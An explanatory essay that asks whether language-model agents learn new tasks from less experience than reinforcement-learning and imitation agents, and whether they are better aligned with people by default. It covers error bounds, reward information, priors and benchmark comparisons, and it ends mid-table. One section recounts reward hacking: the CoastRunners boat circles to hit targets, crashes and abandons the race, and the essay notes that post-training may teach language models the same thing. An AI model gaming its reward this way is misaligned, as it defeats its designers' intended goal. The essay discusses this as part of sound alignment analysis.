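# Are language-model agents more sample-efficient and better aligned with people than reinforcement learning and imitation learning?

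## What is being compared, and what counts as a sample or as alignment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Engineers build agents in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards for the outcomes, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. In imitation learning, the agent learns to reproduce recordings of somebody doing the task. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a network that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Ordinary software describes the situation to the model, the model writes down an action, and the software carries it out.

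Language-model agents may need far less practice at a new task than agents trained only by reinforcement learning or imitation learning, and they may act more as people want without special effort from their makers. Neither claim is easy to check, because "practice" and "what people want" can each mean several things, and because today's language models have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

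### A key, a door and three learners

Door Key is a puzzle in MiniGrid, a set of small two-dimensional worlds that researchers use as test tasks. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green square. Farama's *Door Key*, the documentation page from the foundation that maintains MiniGrid, lists seven actions. Two do nothing in this puzzle, and the other five are turning left, turning right, stepping forward, picking up an object, and toggling, which opens the door.

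The agent's observation at each step consists of the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, the direction it faces and a one-line mission. The state is the full condition of the grid, including the squares out of view. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, which ends at the green square or at a time limit. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and failure earns 0, so an agent that succeeds in half the steps allowed gets 0.55. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed, and each of the three methods is a way to produce a policy.

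Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with random weights, so the agent turns on the spot and bumps into walls. It gets no reward until, by luck, it picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the square in one episode. Until then the algorithm has no success to reinforce, which makes the puzzle harder than it looks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on the 8-by-8 version for ten million steps, and it never reached 80% success. DreamerV3, which learns a model of how the world responds and practises inside that model, reached 80% after 400,000 steps.

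An imitation learner needs a demonstrator, but it doesn't have to find the right sequence of actions by luck, because every recording of a competent player contains the whole sequence. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the network learns to predict from an observation which action the demonstrator chose. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) used a scripted bot as the teacher for a series of tasks in the same kind of grid. In one task, the agent had to find the right key for a locked door somewhere in a maze of rooms, and the imitator succeeded 98.4% of the time after training on a million demonstrations.

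A language-model agent receives the puzzle as text. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a benchmark with its own key-and-door task, prints the grid as rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and "Kg" for the gold key, or describes it in sentences (for example, a gold key one step ahead and a closed gold door to the right). The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a number that stands for a move. It has not been trained on this grid, but it has been trained on a lot of text about keys and doors, so on its first attempt it can already plan to fetch the key before trying the door. An agent's prior is what it assumes about a task before any experience of it, and the random network has almost no prior that is useful here.

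### How engineers make a language-model agent

In the first stage, pretraining, the network trains on text by adjusting its weights to make each next token, a word or a piece of one, more probable given what came before. This is a kind of imitation learning with the writers of the text as demonstrators, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as behaviour cloning. In the next stage, post-training, the model trains on demonstrations of good answers and then on rewards, which may come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

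*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how a model with 375 billion parameters was trained. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A middle stage added about 1.9 trillion more, including recordings of agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged their weights into one model, and trained that model on demonstrations again to close the remaining gaps. The team's software also generated about ten trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, so it is only partly true that such models learn from human writing.

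Other developers combine the same kinds of training in a different order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on demonstrations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes starting with demonstrations, followed by six stages of reward training and then human preferences. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models also get hundreds of billions of tokens of agent-related and long-document data between pretraining and post-training. This matters a good deal here because a model that has never met a particular task may still have read a very large number of records of agents doing similar ones.

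The harness is the prompts, memory, tools and code that turn the finished model's output into actions. It can matter as much as the choice of model. Berseth ran one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, under two harnesses, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a strong hand-written solution. The model scored 0.023 when it had to reply with only an action number, and 0.228 when it was prompted to write a few sentences of reasoning first.

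In the language of reinforcement learning, the model with its harness is simply a policy, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws it that way, as the box that turns observations into actions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues write down what reward training then maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken at step $t$ of a rollout $T$ steps long, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rollouts that the policy produces. The objective is the same whether $\theta$ starts as random numbers or as the weights of a model pretrained on web text.

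So the three methods cannot be compared in pure form. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes that most language-model agents are fine-tuned on expert recordings, which leaves them brittle in situations the recordings do not cover, a familiar weakness of imitation learning. The questions that can be answered are what pretraining contributes, what demonstrations and rewards then add or take away, and how much of the result is due to the harness.

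### Counting samples

Sample efficiency is how little task experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. For their grid worlds, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues defined it as the smallest number of demonstrations, or of reinforcement-learning episodes, that an agent needs to reach 99% success. For a task in which the agent walks to a named object among distractors, they estimated 148,000 to 193,000 demonstrations, compared with 903,000 to 1,114,000 episodes.

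That is a five- or sixfold advantage for imitation if a demonstration and an episode take equal effort to obtain, but they seldom do. A demonstration requires someone who can already do the task, while an episode requires machine time and a way to score the result. The number of demonstrations needed also depends on their source. The imitator needed only about half as many when the recordings came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning instead of the scripted bot, but that count leaves out the roughly one million episodes used to train the agent.

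Researchers use at least six meters, each blind to something.

| Meter | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Single actions taken in the task while the agent learns | Pretraining, and any computation between actions |
| Rollouts | Complete attempts | How long each attempt lasts |
| Demonstrations | Recorded attempts by a competent player | The cost of finding or building that player |
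| Actions on first contact | Moves spent on a task the agent meets for the first time | What the agent has read about similar tasks |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes as it acts | The price of a token, and the cost of slow or expensive actions |
| Money | Bills for model calls, hardware and sometimes people | Whatever somebody else has already paid for |

*MyAG* (2026), a toolkit for analysing language-model agents, measures the weighted sum of input and output tokens separately from the cost of acting in the environment, and notes that there is no widely adopted protocol for measuring agent efficiency. Even the choice between price per token and total cost can change which model looks cheaper. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, Kimi K3 had a higher price per token than Claude Sonnet 5 under the same harness, but it cost less overall because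 it used fewer tokens per episode (0.56 million against 0.73 million). It also performed better.

Berseth's benchmark shows that two agents can be close in score but far apart in the number of environment steps used for training. GPT-5 mini, whose weights stayed fixed, scored 0.309 across 37 tasks, and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 0.287. PPO worked from pixels, however, and the language model from text. The language model used no environment steps for training, while PPO used 296 million, spread over 148 separate networks.

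The language model calls cost about $180 for 3,700 test episodes, and further episodes would cost the same, nearly five cents each. Training the PPO networks took about 150 hours on a graphics processor, but it only has to be done once. At $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume for a faster chip, the training costs $300, and the small networks then cost almost nothing to run. On these assumptions, PPO becomes cheaper somewhere past 6,000 episodes. The language model is therefore the cheaper choice for solving each puzzle once, but not for solving the same puzzles continually.

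Neither account includes building the language model. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million and about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors. To decide whether a fair comparison should count any of that toward solving a key-and-door puzzle, we first need the theory of what each method requires.

### A boat race and three senses of "aligned"

In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players win points by hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the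 track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. DeepMind (2020) explains the cause. Hitting the targets gave a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, which means, roughly, that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, so going round in a circle adds nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets gave a reward on every lap. The training algorithm had worked properly, because circling was the better policy under the reward it was given.

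"Human-aligned" can mean three things here, and the boat fails at all of them. First, it can mean that an agent pursues the intended goal and not only the score. The boat abandoned the race. Second, it can mean that an agent avoids harming others even when harm is rewarded. Nobody is hurt in a video game, but the boat kept colliding because collisions did not stop it from collecting points. Third, it can mean that human partners can predict the agent and work with it. That would be hard for anyone who expected the boat to race, because it went the wrong way up the course.

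An agent can easily be aligned in one of the three senses but not the others, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other two. For example, a boat could win the race by ramming its rivals, which serves the designers' goal but harms everyone else. An agent that copied aggressive human racers would be easy to predict but just as aggressive. Default alignment, in any of these senses, is how far an agent acts as people want when nobody has added anything to its objective or instructions to make it do so. A penalty for collisions might have stopped the ramming, but the boat's behavior under that penalty would not have shown its default alignment.

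Two of the three remedies OpenAI suggested at the time were human feedback on the agent's behaviour and imitation, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later gave the general argument that an agent that imitates aligned people well enough should be aligned too, though even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. Imitation also reproduces the range of things people do, when a designer usually wants only some of them. In a game experiment in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), an agent trained on human play went to three jump pads in about the same proportions as the people had, and it needed additional training with a preference-based reward to go reliably to the one its designers preferred.

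The remaining suggestion resembles an early case for pretraining. An agent might train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing the race. OpenAI also recognized the risk that an agent could learn from racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences, then apply that lesson where the consequences are severe.

### The claim at full strength, and the doubts

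The strongest version of the claim is that a language-model agent needs orders of magnitude less experience of a new task than reinforcement learning from scratch, needs few or no demonstrations, copes better with tasks unlike any in its training, and is better aligned by default in all three senses. Training on human text would explain all of this, because the text describes how keys and doors work, as well as what a race is for and why one does not ram the other boats. A learner that starts from random weights has to learn both kinds of thing from a reward that captures, at best, part of either.

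Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked a coding agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write a program that plays Door Key. The agent needed 1,789 environment steps to reach 80% success, less than a two-hundredth of the number DreamerV3 used. That count includes a hundred-episode check of the program, which may make up most of the total, so a very early draft may have worked.

But the coding agent had read the puzzle's source code, which spells out the rules of movement and reward, and DreamerV3 had not. Access to the code cannot be the whole explanation, because runs without it also ended at 100% success on all four MiniGrid tasks. However, MiniGrid has been public for years, so the web data used to train a language model quite possibly included its code or solutions to it. The 1,789 steps also exclude the coding agent's computation, which the researchers say should count. The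 margin varies by task. On a simulated two-legged walker, where success depends more on balance than on rules, the coding agent took 529,773 steps and PPO took 633,333.

There is a different reason to doubt the alignment half of the claim. Human writing records fraud and cruelty as well as decency, and a model that predicts text well has learned to continue all of it. If a finished language-model agent behaves considerately, that might be because of post-training, which is special effort by its developers and hardly a default. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on rewards that people wrote, like the one OpenAI wrote for the boat, so a language model may learn reward hacking there too.

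## What theory says about the data each method needs

An imitation learner trains on states that its demonstrator reached, but it acts in states that it reaches itself. One mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never reached, where it has no examples to follow, so it is likely to make another.

### How an imitator's mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Then

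$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the imitator's policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the most that a hundred steps can cost. So an imitator that is right 99% of the time on the expert's path might fail at every step of its own. If mistakes did not compound, the extra cost would be only $T\epsilon$, or 1.

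The worst case is possible but contrived. An imitator with an average error of 1% over 100 steps can always get the first step wrong and so never reach the situations it would have handled correctly in the other 99. In a milder case, the imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It then completes 37% of its attempts without a mistake and spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course.

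Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the imitator make its mistakes while the expert watches. Their algorithm, DAgger, starts with ordinary demonstrations. The imitator then attempts the task, the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the imitator retrains on all the labels so far. After enough rounds, the training data covers the states the imitator really visits. Up to a constant, the bound becomes

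$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the imitator's own states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert driver can get back on the road within three steps, $u$ is about 3, and the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 3. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and DAgger is not guaranteed to do any better. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time, because the expert has to label states that nobody competent would ever reach.

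For years the quadratic penalty looked like a basic handicap of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it disappears if the imitator trains with the logarithmic loss, the same one that developers use to pretrain language models. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the expert's action. Summed over a recording, it measures how probable the imitator found the whole sequence. Training on it therefore limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, which is a stronger guarantee than a low average error per step. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the expected shortfall in reward is at most about

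$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner is choosing among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. To come within 1% of $R$, the learner needs roughly 100 × log|Π| demonstrations whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, but not to its square.

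The result holds only if the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent and the learner uses a single policy throughout instead of a separate one for each step. If the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic penalty can return unless mistakes are recoverable. When Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari shooting game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Their text-generation results were less clear.

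The first condition often fails in practice, since people act on knowledge that a recording does not show. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that compounding errors are avoidable in principle in this case, but that efficient algorithms can only partly remove them.

Robots face a worse problem, because they choose joint angles and forces from a continuous range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert moves smoothly and the system is stable. When the actions are discrete, like the words or button presses a language-model agent picks, the error grows at most polynomially. Exponential growth is a worst case even for continuous actions, and the walker, which had them, did not show it.

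### The price of a rare reward

A reinforcement learner has no demonstrations to copy, so it first has to find rewarded behavior by trial and error. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock. A lock with 10 steps and 4 possible actions at each step has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. One sequence opens it and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. A learner that acts at random therefore needs about 1.05 million attempts on average before it first receives a reward. With 20 steps, it would need about 1.1 trillion.

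A learner could halve the average number of attempts by not repeating sequences it has already tried. If the lock clicks after each correct action, the learner can work out the sequence one step at a time, with at most three wrong guesses per step, so it needs no more than 31 attempts.

Real algorithms can exploit this kind of structure. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a lock that random actions would open with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an algorithm called HOMER that solves it by learning to reach each stage and exploring from there. The million attempts are therefore a result of undirected exploration with a single reward at the end. Many standard algorithms, including DQN, explore this way, which may be why ten million steps of Door Key were not enough for DQN.

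### How much an attempt can teach

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it passed or failed gives on average

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, the maximum, and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. For random attempts at the lock it is about 0.00002 bits. A demonstration of the lock, by contrast, reveals which of four actions was right at each of ten steps, which is 2 bits per step and 20 bits in all.

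But somebody had to find the combination first. If the demonstrator searched at random, finding the 20 bits took about a million attempts, which is again 0.00002 bits per attempt.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. The AI company looked at policy-gradient methods, which make the actions in successful attempts more probable. In these methods the reward affects the weights through a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt scored than expected. If $G$ is the update to the weights, $A$ the advantage and $R$ the unknown reward function, then

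$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

The left side is the information that the update contains about the reward, and the right side is the information in the advantage. An update may change billions of weights, but it cannot contain more information about the reward than the advantage, which is a single number. Thinking Machines estimated that a model gains about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised training when each attempt is thousands of tokens long.

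The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits of information at one bit per attempt. It predicted that a small set of adjustable weights could hold that much. Training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own. This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small set of weights would also be enough if the model already nearly had the skill.

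*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers a rough check on the supervised side by estimating that GPT-4's weights had room for about three bits per token of training text. In his November 2025 version of the argument, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a beginner at a hard task nearly always fails, so its rewards provide the least information when it has the most to learn. Something else has to raise its success rate before the rewards become more informative.

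Thinking Machines noted that its argument may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that learns to predict what it will observe next, as DreamerV3 does, can learn from every step, including the steps of failed attempts.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reward training often improves a language model within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. It proposes that the few bits in a reward are all about succeeding at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text are about which word comes next. It notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides far more bits per token but works less well than rewarding them. The author calls the idea speculative and reports no new measurements. The author also accepts Patel's main point, that rewards can move a pretrained model a short distance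 in a precise direction but cannot supply everything that a randomly initialized network lacks.

### What a prior changes

Suppose the agent starts with some idea of how locks work and picks the right action 70% of the time at each step. It succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so it needs about 35 attempts on average, compared with a million for an agent with no prior. If its idea is wrong and it picks the right action only 10% of the time, less often than chance, it needs 10 billion attempts on average, nearly ten thousand times as many as the agent with no prior. Both calculations assume that the agent learns nothing from its failures.

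| Chance of the right action at each step | Average attempts to open the lock | Bits in one pass-or-fail result | Bits in one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 35 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 25% (no prior) | 1.05 million | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 billion | Under 0.00000001 | 33 |

A good prior also narrows the gap between rewards and demonstrations. With no prior, a demonstration is worth about a million pass-or-fail results, but at 70% it is worth only 28. This would explain why reward training can be so wasteful for a randomly initialized network and so quick for a pretrained one.

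One bad assumption can spoil an otherwise good prior. If the agent is right 70% of the time at nine steps but only once in a thousand at the tenth, it needs almost 25,000 attempts on average. An agent that always took the action it rated most likely to be right would open the 70% lock on its first attempt, but it would never open the 10% lock. A bad prior therefore calls for more exploration, and whether language models explore enough to correct one has to be measured.

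Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the lock's arithmetic a general form. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that does not stray too far from the base model. Roughly, $C$ is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. For the lock it is about 35, a million or 10 billion, depending on the prior.

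A standard method that explores only by chance needs a number of rewards that grows with $C$, up to a ceiling set by how closely the policy has to stay to the base model. Deliberate exploration can remove that dependence, so in principle a learner with a poor prior can still learn from few rewards. It would still need a lot of computation, because any algorithm in this framework has to draw at least about $C$ responses from the model, up to the same ceiling. Learning from few rewards also requires the learner to start with a modest set of features that can express the best policy. These features are also prior knowledge, which a randomly initialized network would have to learn.

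Predicting text is a reasonable way to get coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that next-token prediction implicitly leads a model to give good responses some probability, and that coverage improves faster than the average prediction error. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that later reward training mostly raises the probability of successful behaviour already latent in the base model. Base models often catch up with their reward-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. In the lock example, reward training reduces 35 attempts to one or two, but it does little for a lock that needs 10 billion.

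People depend on priors in much the same way. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple platform game. Players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2 when the main visual cues were hidden, and their exploration became close to random. A reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game was barely affected when the researchers hid what objects were and what they were for, because it had never relied on that knowledge.

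### Whether to count the pretraining

The obvious objection is that a language-model agent opens the lock in 35 attempts only because it has already read trillions of words, and the count leaves them out. The usual reply is that the same reading serves many tasks. A simple formula covers both positions:

$$\text{data per task}=\frac{P}{N}+s$$

$P$ is the amount of pretraining data, $N$ is the number of tasks that share that data, and $s$ is the amount of new experience each task needs. For reinforcement learning from scratch, $P$ is zero and $s$ is large.

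The answer depends almost entirely on $N$, the number of tasks the pretraining data is divided over. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens come to 408 billion per task over the 37 tasks in Berseth's benchmark, while PPO used 8 million environment steps per task. Over a billion tasks, the same tokens come to 15,100 per task. The comparison is crude because a token is not an environment step, but at 37 tasks the language model uses more data per task under any sensible conversion between the two.

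For comparing ways of learning, $N$ is better defined as the number of different tasks than as the number of sessions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel observes that AI companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. That makes good business sense, but a small network trained on one puzzle can also play that puzzle a billion times. Pretraining has an advantage only across different tasks for which its prior is good.

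Patel's stronger objection concerns $s$. He argues that even after pretraining, teaching a model each professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and hundreds to thousands of attempts by the model at each practice task. If he is right, much of what looks like quick learning of a new task comes from extensive training on very similar ones. The formula should also include that data, divided by the much smaller number of tasks it helps with.

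People also bring earlier experience to new tasks that isn't counted in the data for those tasks. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. K2-Horizon's pretraining text is about 75,000 times as long. If a person learns, say, 10,000 tasks in a lifetime, that comes to 20,000 words per task, close to the model's figure if its pretraining text is divided among a billion tasks. The model's figure is this low because its text is spread over far more tasks than anyone could learn in one life, not because it learns more from each word.

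*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that counting words understates the data children learn from, because they also see, hear and touch. By its estimate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text corpus contains. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours already has almost two decades of training. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf get much less of this input and are just as intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution served as pretraining, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

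The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, agreed that thirty hours of practice is not comparable with a self-driving company's whole dataset. But he argued that no known algorithm could spend 18 years on general experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The essay's author estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving is far more than thirty hours, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't refute Byrnes's argument.

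For an engineer who already has access to a language model, only $s$ matters, because the pretraining data $P$ has already been used. But when comparing how much each method learns from its data, leaving out $P$ gives the language model credit for work that pretraining did. Experiments that start every learner from the same pretrained model avoid the dispute over whether to count $P$, because it is the same for all learners.

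## Benchmarks that give rival kinds of agent the same tasks

Most published comparisons give the agents the same tasks but let them differ in everything else. An early example, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), introduced a way of prompting a language model to write down thoughts between its actions, and tested it on two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as rinsing an egg and putting it in the microwave. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that matches a written request. The team used PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without training it further, and put two worked examples in the prompt for ALFWorld and one for WebShop. PaLM completed 71% of the ALFWorld games with its best prompt and 57% on average across prompts, while an agent trained by imitation completed 37%. On WebShop, PaLM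 succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 29.1% for an imitation learner and 28.7% for the same learner after further training on rewards.

A year later, *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result in simulated motorway driving. Every simulated second, GPT-3.5 received a written description of the traffic and notes on similar situations, and chose whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane. After a crash, GPT-4 identified the decision that had caused it and added a corrected version to the notes. With 40 notes, the agent drove for 30 seconds without a collision 70% of the time. GRAD, a reinforcement learner designed for driving, reached 69% after 600,000 training episodes. When the team moved both agents to a busier road with five lanes instead of four, DiLu's success rate fell to 35%, and GRAD lost 85% of its performance, which would leave it at about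 10%.

### How strong the early baselines were

The 37% on ALFWorld is the score of BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built to go with the benchmark in *ALFWorld* (2020). They trained it with DAgger for 100,000 episodes, using a rule-based program as the expert. Despite all this practice, BUTLER was a weak imitator. It started with random weights, apart from its word embeddings (the numerical codes that stand for words). It also had to handle all six kinds of chore with one policy, whereas PaLM's prompt always contained examples of the kind of chore it faced. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate BUTLER for each kind of chore. Weighting those results by the number of test games of each kind gives about 52%, close to PaLM's average of 57%.

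In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) had already trained a much stronger imitator by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 345 million parameters, on 3,553 demonstrations. It completed 95% of the unseen test games. Yao, Zhao and colleagues mention this result in a footnote but leave it out of their comparison because the model had trained on all the kinds of chore together. However, the BUTLER that scored 37% had also trained that way. The best imitation learner therefore beat the best ReAct prompt by 24 percentage points, but it used about 200 times as many demonstrations as the 18 that the ReAct team wrote.

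GPT-2's success is also evidence for pretraining. Micheli and Fleuret compare it with an earlier imitator that had almost no pretraining, trained on the same demonstrations and completed 9% of the games. The two networks also differed in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. With only 42 demonstrations, GPT-2 completed 40% of the games, and it reached 60% after practising in the game and training on its own successful attempts.

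The ALFWorld results omit reinforcement learning from scratch because it failed. Shridhar and colleagues rewarded an agent for completing chores, but it had to compose each command one token at a time. They put the probability of producing a valid ten-token command by chance at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which corresponds to roughly 20,000 options for each token.

Both agents that ReAct beat on WebShop were built from pretrained language models. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one small model, BART, to write search queries and another, BERT, to choose which button to click. They trained both on 1,012 recordings of people shopping, and then trained one version further with reinforcement learning on 10,587 requests. When they started the button-chooser with random weights instead of pretrained ones, its success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. Reinforcement learning without the recordings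 did worse than a fixed rule that searches for the exact text of the request and buys the first result.

On WebShop, ReAct therefore used one huge pretrained model with a single example to beat two small pretrained models with a thousand. Nearly all of its lead came from the harness, since PaLM without the written thoughts succeeded 30.1% of the time, about the same as the imitation learner. Expert human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time.

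How well ReAct prompting works also depends on the model. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which trains language models on rewards in the same two benchmarks, reports ReAct prompting as a baseline for two Qwen2.5 models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 12.8% of the ALFWorld games and the 7-billion-parameter model completed 31.2%, so both did worse than BUTLER. Unlike PaLM, which needed only a few examples, these smaller models needed training.

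The ratio between GRAD's 600,000 and DiLu's 40 does not measure sample efficiency, because the two figures count different things. An appendix gives GRAD's figure in action steps, not episodes, which would be only 20,000 drives of 30 steps each. DiLu's figure counts the notes in its memory, not the drives that produced them, and people wrote the first five notes. Each kind of road also had only ten test scenarios, too few to distinguish 70% from 69%. The larger gap on the busier road is better evidence, though it still comes from a small test.

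GRAD was also trained for a different goal. It earned 0.2 for each step it survived and up to 0.8 more for speed. It would earn 7 points by driving at top speed and crashing after seven seconds, but only 6 by crawling safely for all thirty. Driving fast without crashing would still earn the most, but the reward makes some risk worth taking. GPT-3.5 was instructed to drive safely, and the test counted only collisions. Wen and colleagues blame GRAD's failures to brake on reinforcement learning's tendency to fit its environment without human driving knowledge. The reward is a simpler explanation, and the problem resembles what went wrong with the boat in CoastRunners.

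With only its common sense and no notes, GPT-3.5 never completed a drive and usually crashed within five seconds. It also took 5 to 10 seconds to make each decision while the simulation was paused, but a real car would have needed a decision every second.

### Three kinds of agent on 37 puzzles

Berseth's Agentick, published in May 2026, gives every agent the same 3,700 test episodes. Its 37 grid puzzles fall into six categories, and each has four levels of difficulty, from easy to expert. A generator lays out a new grid for each episode, with 25 test episodes per puzzle and level. The score compares an agent's return with those of two reference players:

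$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent's return}-\text{random player's return}}{\text{oracle's return}-\text{random player's return}}$$

The oracle is a program written for each puzzle, with access to exact positions and a path-finder. If random play earns 0.1 and the oracle earns 0.9, an agent that earns 0.5 is halfway between the two, so it scores 0.5. An agent can score above 1 because some oracles are not optimal, particularly where other characters move unpredictably.

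Berseth tested three regimes. In the first, frozen language models read the grid as text, along with a description of the task, and chose a move without practice. In the second, PPO trained 148 networks, one for each level of each puzzle, for two million steps each on small greyscale images. In the third, Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, trained on 250,000 examples, each pairing a grid with the oracle's move.

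| Category (number of puzzles) | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5 mini, frozen | PPO | Qwen3.5-4B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (8) | **0.568** | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| Planning (9) | **0.557** | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.313 |
| Reasoning (8) | **0.445** | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Memory (4) | **0.413** | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
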